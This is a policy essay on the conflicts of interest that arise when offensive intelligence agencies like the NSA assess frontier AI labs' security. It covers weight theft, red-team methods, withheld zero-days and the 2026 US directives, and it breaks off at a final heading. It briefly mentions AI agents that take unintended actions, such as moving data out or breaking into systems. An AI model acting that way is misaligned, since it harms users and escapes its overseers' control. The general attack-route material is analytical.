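# Conflicts of interest when offensive intelligence agencies assess AI lab security

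## What an assessor of a lab learns, and where its interests can conflict

A security assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) lab, a company that develops the most advanced, or frontier, AI models, tests how well the lab protects its models, code, staff and buildings against theft and sabotage. Private firms sell these assessments, but signals intelligence agencies, which collect intelligence from communications and computer systems, have the most practice at breaking into well-defended networks on behalf of a state. Examples are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ in Britain. These agencies have both an offensive mission (breaking into other people's systems) and a defensive one (protecting their own side's), and the NSA now also wants the labs' models for its own work. A lab that lets such an agency in gets an expert tester that has other uses for what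 it finds. Some people would welcome the agencies, some would keep them out, and some would let them in under conditions.

### What there is to steal

The most valuable thing a lab owns is a very large file of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and anyone who copies the finished file can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 paper from the research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both models are long out of date, but the figures show how much more it costs to train a model than to run it. A thief doesn't need to gather the data, do the research or buy most of the chips, and also escapes the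 developer's monitoring and usage limits.

A state would want a model's weights for what the model can do. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the US lab Anthropic withheld the first version of its Mythos model from the public because it feared misuse of the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. A foreign intelligence service with the weights would have the same ability without being bound by Anthropic's terms of service. Governments therefore also have a reason to protect the weights. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reports that the NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 after an internal study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge.

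Besides model weights, an assessor may come across the techniques and design know-how that a lab uses to make its models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, improvements of this kind halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. This know-how sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a lab can at least watch for that much data leaving the building, but it can't make an assessor forget a training technique.

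### What a state-grade test involves

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that labs could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

RAND also lists 38 ways to get model weights, including unpatched software, hidden backdoors, wiretaps, break-ins and bribery. A defense against one does little to stop the others, so a test that imitates a hostile state has to combine several quite different kinds of work.

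Network intrusion is the familiar part of a security assessment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian US cyber-defence agency, runs such tests on other organisations. In one, CISA reports, its team got into a Windows network by phishing, found unsecured administrator credentials, took control of the whole domain and then moved into an outside partner's network. The defenders noticed nothing during the first phase. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes a test at another organisation, where three employees clicked malicious links and security staff cut off each machine within about 20 minutes. CISA then had the organisation's IT staff run the testers' program on an internal machine so that the exercise could continue, and the team still took control of the domain.

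Testers who review a lab's code and access controls start with more information and access than an outside attacker would. At SL3, RAND wants an elite external team to receive the system design, the source code and a set of employee credentials, which let it act as a disloyal insider. The team generally gets any access it requests if that would let it test another part of the system. At SL4, some testers start at the server that stores the weights and look for ways to get data out.

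Testers also try to get past the locks, guards and entry systems of offices and data centres. RAND's benchmark for SL3 covers staff too, with background checks for every employee and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. At SL4 it adds occasional integrity tests.

### What the assessor holds afterwards

By the end, the assessor knows a good deal that the lab would not want anyone else to know:

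- Flaws in commercial products. Labs use remote-access software, cloud tools and network equipment that thousands of other organisations also use. The testers may come across a zero-day, an exploitable flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about. At SL5 they go looking for them.
- The lab's own misconfigurations, such as a default password or an account with too many permissions. These are dull and very effective. In the CISA tests that Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* covers, one way in was a web application that still had its default login. The lab can usually fix such things quickly, provided somebody tells it.
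- A map of the network: which machines hold the weights, who can reach them, what the monitoring misses, perhaps which tempting files are decoys. Changing a password takes a minute, but rebuilding a network takes far longer, so the map stays useful.
- Knowledge of the staff. The testers know who clicked on the link, who holds the keys and, if they helped with vetting, who has debts or relatives abroad.
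- Possibly the weights. A test that succeeds completely leaves the tester standing where the thief would stand. A cautious lab would have the team go after a dummy file.

The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, warns that letting outsiders into a system adds risk. It recommends vetting them, giving each tester a separate administrator account that is closed when the work ends, and holding them to nondisclosure agreements and rules for deleting what they collect. These measures suit contractors but work less well on an intelligence agency, because the lab has little way to check what the agency deleted, and the testers will remember some of the most useful findings.

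### Conflict of interest, carelessness and bad faith

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes one as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment about a primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient, and a secondary interest might be a drug company's fee. The primary interest of a lab's assessor is to give the lab a full and accurate account of its weaknesses without leaving it worse off.

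The committee stresses that finding a conflict of interest is a judgment about a situation, not about the person in it. The conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it. The committee does not look into motives, because outsiders can rarely establish them. It also does not wait to judge the results, because competent judges may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Both reasons are stronger when the assessor's files are secret.

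An assessor's incompetence, bad faith and conflict of interest are different problems, but a tool left behind after an assessment can look the same to the lab in all three cases. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test in which the agency's team first got in through a web shell, a small script that lets a remote user run commands on a web server. A third party had left it there after an earlier security assessment. The earlier testers most likely forgot to remove it, which is incompetence. Leaving it on purpose so they could come back would be bad faith. If their employer also broke into networks as part of its work, it would have a conflict of interest even if it never touched the script, because it would have a reason to clean up less thoroughly.

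The state gives an intelligence agency the duty to collect intelligence, so the agency can't turn it down the way a doctor can turn down a fee. An official who keeps quiet about a useful flaw may be doing that job well. The National Academies use a separate term, conflict of obligation, for a clash between two legitimate duties where nobody can say in advance which should win. That term fits an agency such as the NSA better than "conflict of interest" does. The conflict is also harder to resolve, because nobody can simply tell the agency to stop collecting intelligence. The lab is equally exposed whichever term applies.

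### Five conflicts

Some of an agency's other interests can lead it to withhold a weakness from the lab or slant its verdict. Others can harm the lab even if the report is accurate.

An agency that assesses a lab may want to keep a flaw it finds for its own operations. If its testers find a zero-day in the lab's remote-access software, and a foreign ministry the agency spies on runs the same software, telling the maker would protect the lab but stop the agency from using the flaw against the ministry. The lab's own misconfigurations raise this problem much less, since they exist nowhere else. The NSA already does both defensive and offensive work. According to Defense One, current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency is trying out Mythos both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and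 Iranian ones.

The NSA has more or less said that it has the second interest, *wanting the model or the weights*. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued that June, told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay. An agency can use a model through the company's own service without having the weights, but it can lose that access, as parts of the NSA temporarily did with Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or by other means, that no company can switch off or secretly alter a system on which the armed forces depend. An agency with its own copy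 of the weights would worry much less about losing a model or having it altered, and an assessor that has just mapped the route to the weights knows where they are. An agency that assesses a lab therefore has a motive and an opportunity to steal the weights, but this is not evidence that any agency has done so.

An agency might also *plant or tolerate a weakness*. Planting one means putting in a backdoor, a hidden way in known to whoever made it, as US and West German intelligence did with the cipher machines of the Swiss firm Crypto AG. Tolerating one takes less effort. An agency that can already read the traffic of a certain encryption product could leave it off the list of things for the lab to replace. The lab would then get a clean report despite a weakness that a foreign service might also find.

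*Collecting intelligence on the lab's people or customers* does not require a security flaw. Staff vetting produces files that would help an agency recruit informants, and RAND lists bribing and extorting employees among the ways to obtain model weights. A tester with access to the lab's logs could read what a foreign government's employees have asked the lab's chatbot. The assessment could still be accurate, and the lab might never learn of the collection.

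Finally, the assessor may belong to a government that buys from the lab or is in a dispute with it, which creates a risk of *favouring or punishing a supplier*. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The label came from a dispute over terms of use, not a security test, but a harsh test result would have been useful to the Pentagon. An assessor can also be inclined to leniency, because an agency that relies on a product has a reason not to find it insecure. Defense One reports that the NSA obtained carve-outs that let it keep using Anthropic's models. Every supplier has more to lose under NSPM-11, which directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly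 act against its policies.

### Testing the model and testing the lab

Most current US government programmes test what a model can do, such as whether it can write a working cyberattack. A lab assessment instead tests whether someone could steal the model. The phrase "AI security" covers both, which causes a lot of confusion.

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), belongs to the first kind. It sets up a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and has the NSA's director decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's civilian model-testing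 body, also tests models. Even its red-teaming, or trial attacks, targets models. NIST, its parent agency, describes a competition run with the firm Gray Swan that collected participants' strategies for attacking AI systems.

Public debate has also mostly been about evaluating models. *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon's June 2026 overview, describes a debate over whether an intelligence agency should house model evaluation, which OpenAI and others want a civilian body to lead. A model tester can often work through an ordinary interface and learn nothing about the lab's network or staff. An agency testing models this way could still want the model or favour a supplier, but the other three conflicts mostly depend on access to the inside of the company.

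Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 covers help with a lab's own defences. In it, the president tells the NSA's AI Security Center and the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and strengthening the physical and cyber security of data centres. The memorandum's phrase "AI red-team exercises" could mean attacks on a model or attacks on a lab. The centre, which the NSA now calls its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines security broadly enough to cover both, from a system "revealing the wrong thing" to outright theft.

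The two documents also differ in the protections they give a company. The executive order makes early access to models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use. An agency might learn far more under Section 4(c) of the memorandum, but the published text of that section has no matching requirements. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

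## The case for letting signals intelligence agencies test labs

Supporters of agency testing argue that labs have to plan for theft by foreign intelligence services, which have more money, patience and tools than criminals do. A lab that worried only about criminals could hire a private testing firm, but the people who know best how a foreign service would steal from a lab mostly work for rival intelligence agencies. Signals intelligence agencies also track foreign hackers, so they may know who is targeting a lab before the lab does. And if a rival state stole a lab's model weights, the agency's own country would suffer, so the agency should want the lab's defences to hold.

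### Knowing how the attack works

VandeHei (2026), in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models. The article is about testing models, but the same reasoning applies to testing labs. Testers can only try the methods they know. Private firms learn from published incidents and their own past jobs, so they may miss a method that nobody has yet caught a state using. An agency that runs offensive operations has probably seen some of those methods, and it knows which alarms defenders tend to ignore. When General Paul Nakasone, then NSA director, announced the agency's AI Security Center in 2023, he gave the NSA's "unique talent and expertise" as a reason for putting it there, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*.

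But private firms can also find some serious weaknesses. In CISA's tests, phishing and a default password got testers into important networks, and a competent private firm would have tried both. RAND expected labs to need the national security community's help only for SL5, the highest security level. A lab still far from SL3 would gain much less from an agency's skills but take much the same risks by letting it in.

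The US government also has few other testers to send. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote after the June 2026 executive order that the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. The White House wanted to cut a further $700 million from CISA's budget. The NSA, meanwhile, has a directorate for cybersecurity. This is a good reason to turn to the NSA in 2026, but it would be weaker if Congress rebuilt CISA.

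### Knowing who is after the labs

The second advantage is that an agency reading a foreign service's communications might learn which lab the service has picked, which employee it has approached or which supplier it has broken into. In his answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Rudd, who became NSA director that March, wrote that the agency had made significant progress in sharing foreign cyber threat information with defence contractors and AI companies. He described its AI Security Center as combining the agency's knowledge of AI research, cybersecurity and foreign intelligence.

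The labs get limited information this way. Rudd promised to share *unclassified* information that helps companies protect their networks, while protecting classified information. The most useful warnings may be classified because sharing them would reveal a source.

A test can help a lab benefit from some intelligence that an agency can't share. Suppose the NSA has watched a foreign service break into companies through a particular weakness in their server management software. It may be unable to tell a lab about this, but its testers can still try the same route. The lab then learns whether the route is open without learning how the agency thought of it. This is probably the best reason for an agency to test a lab itself and not just send advice. But it works only if the testers know what the agency's spies know, so separating the two would reduce the benefit as well as the conflict of interest.

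### The AI Security Center

The NSA's AI Security Center is the main attempt to put this case into practice. Nakasone announced it in September 2023 and placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies to protect the US defence industry. In *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*, Matishak quotes him as saying the new centre would be the agency's "focal point" for using foreign intelligence insights, writing best practices and building risk frameworks. It would also help industry "understand the threats against their intellectual property". On its website, the NSA describes the goal as defending the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, academia and other parts of government. In 2024 Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, said the centre could add value by protecting intellectual property and defending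 models, the U.S. Air Force reported.

Congress later put the centre into law. Senator Mark Warner summarised its statutory duties in a question to Rudd that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published. The centre must give guidance on security threats to AI systems, give guidance on protecting AI technology from theft by hostile states, promote secure AI use in national security systems, and do whatever else the director considers appropriate. Warner's summary includes no explicit power to test a company, so the centre would presumably need a lab's consent and would rely on the last, open-ended duty.

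The head of the centre reports, through a few layers of management, to a director who runs signals intelligence and also commands US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations. Fortune noted in 2023 that the job puts one person in charge of cyber-defence, cyber-offence and surveillance. Rudd defended the arrangement in written answers to the Senate, saying that the two organisations' missions are "inextricably linked" and that splitting them could slow operations. People who want the NSA to test labs can similarly argue that defenders benefit from working near attackers. But a lab has to consider that the person who receives its test results is also responsible for cyber attacks.

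The AI Security Center's place in the agency may soon change. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that Rudd is replacing the NSA's directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. His sources expected the hacking group Tailored Access Operations to join global intelligence, but could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. If the AI Security Center joined the cybersecurity centre, its chief's main job would still be defence. If it joined the AI centre, its chief might spend more time bringing AI into the agency's own work. In late October the NSA (2026) website still listed it under the Collaboration Center.

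The centre still deals with ordinary AI systems despite its change of name to Super Intelligence Security Center. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the whole federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls the change President Trump's attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

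### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Two directives in June 2026 gave the NSA a much larger role in dealing with the labs. One was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to set up a classified hacking benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access to models.

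The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to count as covered. After the government's 30 days with the model, the developer can help choose the trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, and that his adviser David Sacks praised the shorter period because labs could comply without delaying a release.

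Section 3 of the order rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, on what remains compulsory: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order never defines "covered frontier model." According to the report, participating companies can expect closer help with security but also more probing questions about their architecture, training data and red-team results. It adds that putting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. A lab that shares its secrets with the NSA for help protecting them from spies therefore also depends on the NSA's own security.

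The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it. So outsiders can't check whether the protections the order asks for, such as limits on what the government does with a model, are in the final terms. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. The administration, he writes, has rejected or pulled back several, which is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary scheme.

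### Section 4(c) of NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), three days after the order. Most of it concerns the government's own use of AI, but Section 4(c), on security partnerships with willing companies, could bring the NSA inside a lab.

The memorandum's list of what a partnership may include fits the case for the agencies fairly well. Threat intelligence identifies likely attackers, and joint red-team exercises draw on the agencies' knowledge of attacks. Governments may have the clearest advantage in vetting staff, because a private screening firm can look up debts and convictions but can't search classified files on foreign intelligence officers. The memorandum also lists data-centre security, security research that companies cannot do alone, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The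 technical support matters because the NSA's defensive work has centred on government systems and the defence industry, which can leave out a company that sells mainly to the public.

Everything on the list is optional for both the agencies and the companies, so a lab could accept threat briefings but refuse a red team. The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. By the same date, the NSA and other agencies had to draft baseline AI security practices and standard testing methods for the government's own AI systems. The NSA could also use these to assess labs, though the memorandum does not ask it to.

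### What the NSA had done by December 2026

Little of this was publicly known to have happened by early December. In August, Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, asked for access to all the models and spoke of many conversations with frontier companies, but he did not name any, Defense One reported. The sharing of threat information with AI companies that Rudd described had begun by January, before Section 4(c) existed.

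The clearest public step came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory about Chinese companies distilling American models, which means training their own models on the answers of better ones. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The advisory fits Section 4(c), which names distillation attacks as something the partnerships should help with. But a company can distil a model through the ordinary public service without breaking into anything, so the advisory is weak evidence of what the NSA could do for a lab's network.

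On 20 October the NSA's renamed centre joined NIST, CISA and others in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. These are incidents where an AI agent takes significant actions that its user did not intend, such as moving sensitive data out or breaking into a system. The practices are useful to labs, but they deal with the behaviour of labs' own models rather than attacks on labs by foreign states.

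No lab appears to have announced an NSA red-team exercise on its network or an arrangement for vetting its staff. Either could exist in secret, since the labs and the administration kept their talks about encryption quiet for months. But VandeHei, who reported on those talks, still describes the labs as securing and policing themselves. For now the case for agency testing rests on the agencies' expertise, and there is no public example of one testing a frontier lab well.

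### How far the interests align

The NSA has a stronger reason than a private firm to find holes in a lab's defences. A firm that misses one might lose a client, but if China uses it to take the weights, the NSA has to defend military networks against the stolen model. This is the best form of the argument that the agency's interests align with the lab's, and it mostly holds for theft by a rival. The agency loses nothing when a lab closes an account with too many permissions or moves its weights to a better-guarded server. It might have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in a widely used product, but a first test is likely to find mostly the lab's own mistakes.

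The argument covers only companies that the agency's government counts as its own. Section 4(c) is about "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies".

The argument is also weaker when the possible intruder is the agency itself. In the encryption talks, for example, VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The labs didn't want it stolen either. But the NSA is a codebreaking agency, and Rudd told the Senate that widespread encryption is a significant challenge for intelligence and that the NSA should play a central role in addressing it. The labs and the NSA could agree to keep the results from China and still disagree about whether the NSA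 should have a copy.

A defender of the agencies can reply that the NSA has no need to steal what it can ask for or buy. That is a fair point about most models most of the time, but it is weaker in a dispute, when a company may refuse, and weaker still for things the company doesn't sell, such as the weights. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, gives two readings of NSPM-11. Vinh Nguyen's is more useful here because he was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer and is sympathetic to the memorandum. He notes that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they don't own. Since the government can't outbuild the labs, he argues, it shapes its relationship with them by offering contracts and partnerships on security research and threat intelligence, and by threatening to end the contracts if a company can disable a system the government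 depends on. He calls this "manufacturing leverage".

If Nguyen is right, the security help is partly a bargaining tool. An agency that wants leverage over a lab still wants it protected from the Chinese government, but has less reason to want it so secure and independent that it could easily refuse the US government.

An honest test can also harm a lab's interests. Fear of theft was one of the officials' reasons for asking the labs to stop a line of research. A lab that gives the government a detailed list of its weaknesses strengthens the case for the next such request. That request might be wise, but the lab's managers will expect it, and they may show the testers less than a proper assessment needs.

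Testing under Section 4(c) is at least voluntary, so if one lab caught the NSA using a test for its own ends, the others would probably stop inviting it in. How much this restrains the agency depends on its chance of getting caught, and a lab would struggle to catch testers who are better at hiding their activity than its staff are at detecting it.

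## The case against relying on them

Critics of agency testing also argue that a skilled tester who misuses a test is hard to catch. Most accept that the agencies are good at this work, but object that a lab can't tell whether the testers have reported everything they found, and that secrecy keeps anyone else from finding out. They also doubt that the officials who promise good behaviour will be the ones making later decisions.

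### Two missions in one agency

Much of this criticism dates from 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked the agency's documents. In *It's Time to Break Up the NSA* (2014), the security technologist Bruce Schneier sorted the programmes they exposed into good (hacking chosen foreign targets), bad (collecting ordinary people's calls and messages in bulk) and very bad (deliberate sabotage). His main example of sabotage was BULLRUN, a programme that tried to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and other products.

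Schneier thought the NSA had come to put intelligence gathering ahead of security, especially since its director also commanded US Cyber Command. A month earlier, his *How the NSA Threatens National Security* (2014) had argued that security should come first. But he also wrote that the country needs the NSA's expertise to secure its networks, and that the agency could do this work openly.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, has published an argument for splitting the NSA. According to that argument, the conflict between the agency's intelligence and security missions is worst when outsiders need its help, as an AI lab would.

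Schneier's essays, now almost thirteen years old, are good evidence that the NSA was willing to weaken commercial products, as are the cases of Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator with a suspected NSA backdoor. They are weaker evidence of how the agency would treat an American company that had asked for protection.

### What a lab can't see

The lab's staff can check whether a reported vulnerability is real, but they can't tell from the report whether the assessor left any out. A report that lists no vulnerabilities could mean that the network is secure, that the testers missed something, or that they found something and kept it to themselves.

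Later events would do little to expose an agency that withheld a vulnerability. If a foreign service stole the weights through a route the testers had deliberately left out of their report, the lab would probably conclude that they had missed it, since good testers do miss things, and the agency's reputation would barely suffer. This weakens the argument that agencies will report honestly because labs would stop inviting one that cheated. A second tester might find the same hole, but that wouldn't show that the first one knew about it.

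The lab could also plant a mistake in its own network to see whether the testers report it. But the findings an agency might withhold are flaws in widely used products, and a lab can't easily plant a zero-day in another company's firewall.

An agency might omit findings without acting in bad faith. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd interprets Executive Order 14409 as letting the NSA's director decide when to share model assessments with developers. If the agency handled security assessments the same way, a lab would receive only what the director thought appropriate.

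### An illustrative example

In this example, which uses invented figures, half of 1,000 labs have one serious flaw and the other half have none. The assessor has an 80% chance of finding each flaw and never raises a false alarm.

Suppose an assessor examines 1,000 labs, 500 of which have a serious flaw. It finds the flaw at 400 of those labs and misses it at 100. If it reports every flaw it finds, the 500 sound labs and the 100 with missed flaws all get clean reports. A lab with a clean report then has a 100 in 600 chance of a serious flaw, or about 17%.

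If the assessor withholds one finding in five, it reports only 320 of its 400 findings. Then 680 labs get a clean report, and 180 of them have a flaw (100 missed and 80 withheld). The chance that a lab with a clean report has a flaw rises to about 26%.

For other figures, let *p* be the prior chance of a flaw, *d* the chance of finding it and *w* the share of findings withheld:

P(flaw | clean report) = *p*(1 − *d*(1 − *w*)) / [*p*(1 − *d*(1 − *w*)) + (1 − *p*)]

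With *p* = 0.5, *d* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.2, this gives 0.18 / 0.68. The table adds two less skilled assessors who report everything.

| Assessor | Clean reports | Flawed labs among them | Chance of a flaw | Flaws the assessor keeps to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80%, reports all | 600 | 100 | 17% | 0 |
| Finds 80%, withholds one in five | 680 | 180 | 26% | 80 |
| Finds 64%, reports all | 680 | 180 | 26% | 0 |
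| Finds 50%, reports all | 750 | 250 | 33% | 0 |

An expert who finds 80% of a lab's flaws but withholds one finding in five reports 64% of them, and the lab cannot tell this expert from an honest tester who finds 64%. An honest tester who finds only half of the flaws leaves more labs exposed than the secretive expert does.

The last column supports the critics' best argument. At 80 labs, one more party now knows a way in and the lab trusts its defences more, so those labs would have been better off without the test. But another 320 labs learned of a flaw and could fix it.

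One in five is probably too high for a first test, which would mostly find the lab's own misconfigurations. It might be too low for a lab that has already fixed those, because more of the remaining flaws would be in commercial products. Outsiders cannot find out the real figure.

### When the agency's copy leaks

A withheld flaw can spread beyond the agency that withheld it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made this argument after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools in 2016. According to EFF's *The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is Unaccountable, Secretive, and Nonbinding*, the tools exploited zero-days in Cisco and Fortinet firewalls. The Shadow Brokers claimed to have hacked the NSA's hackers, but others suspected an insider, and Snowden suggested that operators had failed to clean up old servers.

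EFF concluded that the NSA is "not a perfect fortress". Each time the agency keeps a flaw secret, it risks a hostile state or criminal finding it too. The public can't judge that risk without data on how often two parties find the same flaw. EFF accepts that the government may sometimes keep flaws for intelligence work. It objects that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the US procedure for deciding which flaws to keep, was secret and non-binding, so outsiders had to take the agency's word for the results.

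A leaked agency file on a lab could do more damage than a leaked firewall exploit, since the file might contain both the exploit and a map of the network behind the firewall.

### Secrecy and the 2026 order

In 2026, critics have mostly written about the NSA director's power to decide which models count as covered frontier models. That power concerns model testing, so their criticism applies to lab security only by analogy.

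Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that there is a reason to classify the benchmark, since publishing it would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The criteria and results also can't be obtained through freedom of information requests. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes some criteria and keeps records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has much less information it can use to challenge the assessment.

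The law firm Ropes & Gray says developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and apply it. No outsider has both the access and the expertise to catch a mistake, so even an honest error could go uncorrected.

Budd wrote his letter in response to reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its results. He pointed out that its published work had exposed serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and wanted it and CAISI to work together.

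Objections come from both the right and the left. *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), in the conservative outlet The Blaze, asks how much technical judgment a republic should hand to its security bureaucracy. Guariglia (2026) complained in a June statement for EFF that government secrecy keeps the public and lawmakers from knowing when generative AI models make mistakes. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the testing framework by September. VandeHei describes the NSA's review of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government and the labs handled the encryption findings.

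Publication would be a weaker check on lab assessments, because a public list of unfixed holes would help thieves. An agency could still publish its methods, or the number of flaws it found and the number it reported to the lab, but someone with access to the files would have to verify those numbers.

### Promises that other officials can undo

The head of the NSA's AI Security Center might sincerely promise a lab that its test results will never leave the centre, but keeping that promise would depend on superiors and successors who never made it. The Brennan Center describes a "politically motivated purge" of the NSA's leadership in 2025. Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order within days of taking office that January. A later president could likewise revoke the 2026 directives, and any protections in them, after the lab had handed over a network map it could not get back.

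Another department can also act against a company that the NSA is working with. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could not provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. Parts of the NSA also lost access because of the restriction, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The NSA couldn't protect its own access, so it could hardly have guaranteed Anthropic's business.

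The encryption talks, which led to the request to pause, are probably the most worrying precedent for a lab considering sharing sensitive information. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reports that the agency was also considering a right to a "first look" at significant code-breaking results and security clearances for researchers. One source said some non-American cryptographers might find their own work classified and be barred from reading it. If an agency classified its report on a lab's defences, the lab's foreign engineers might likewise be unable to read about the weaknesses they had to fix.

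Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, saying that encryption was a "special case" because of its strong interest in it. He may be right about encryption, but the government could claim a similar interest in the security of frontier weights.

Outsiders also have no way to verify the NSA's assurances about human oversight, so these do little to settle the matter. Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said in August that humans would always "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complied with the law, Defense One reported.

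### Private testers and foreign spies

Private testers have conflicts of interest too. A commercial firm wants the lab to hire it again, so it may soften a harsh verdict or agree not to test an embarrassing part of the network. The risk is greatest when the lab is paying for a certificate to show a regulator or customer. It is lower when the lab wants to find its weaknesses, because a firm can justify its fee by finding a serious one. The firm could sell a zero-day on the side, but it has no official duty to collect intelligence. The lab can also hire a competitor the following year or sue for breach of contract, and both are much harder when the tester is an intelligence agency.

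The more difficult objection is that refusing an agency's help leaves labs open to other states. In the illustrative example, all 500 flawed labs stay flawed if no one tests them. The assessor that withholds one finding in five still cuts that number to 180, if the labs fix what it reports. An American lab would probably suffer more if China stole its weights than if the NSA kept a file on how to steal them.

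Critics can reply that labs don't have to choose between the NSA and no test, since an honest private firm that found 64% of the flaws would leave as few in place as the NSA would. A private firm could plausibly find that share of flaws involving phishing, weak passwords and careless permissions, but it is much less certain that it could do so for flaws that a top foreign intelligence service would exploit.

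### What the critics would use instead

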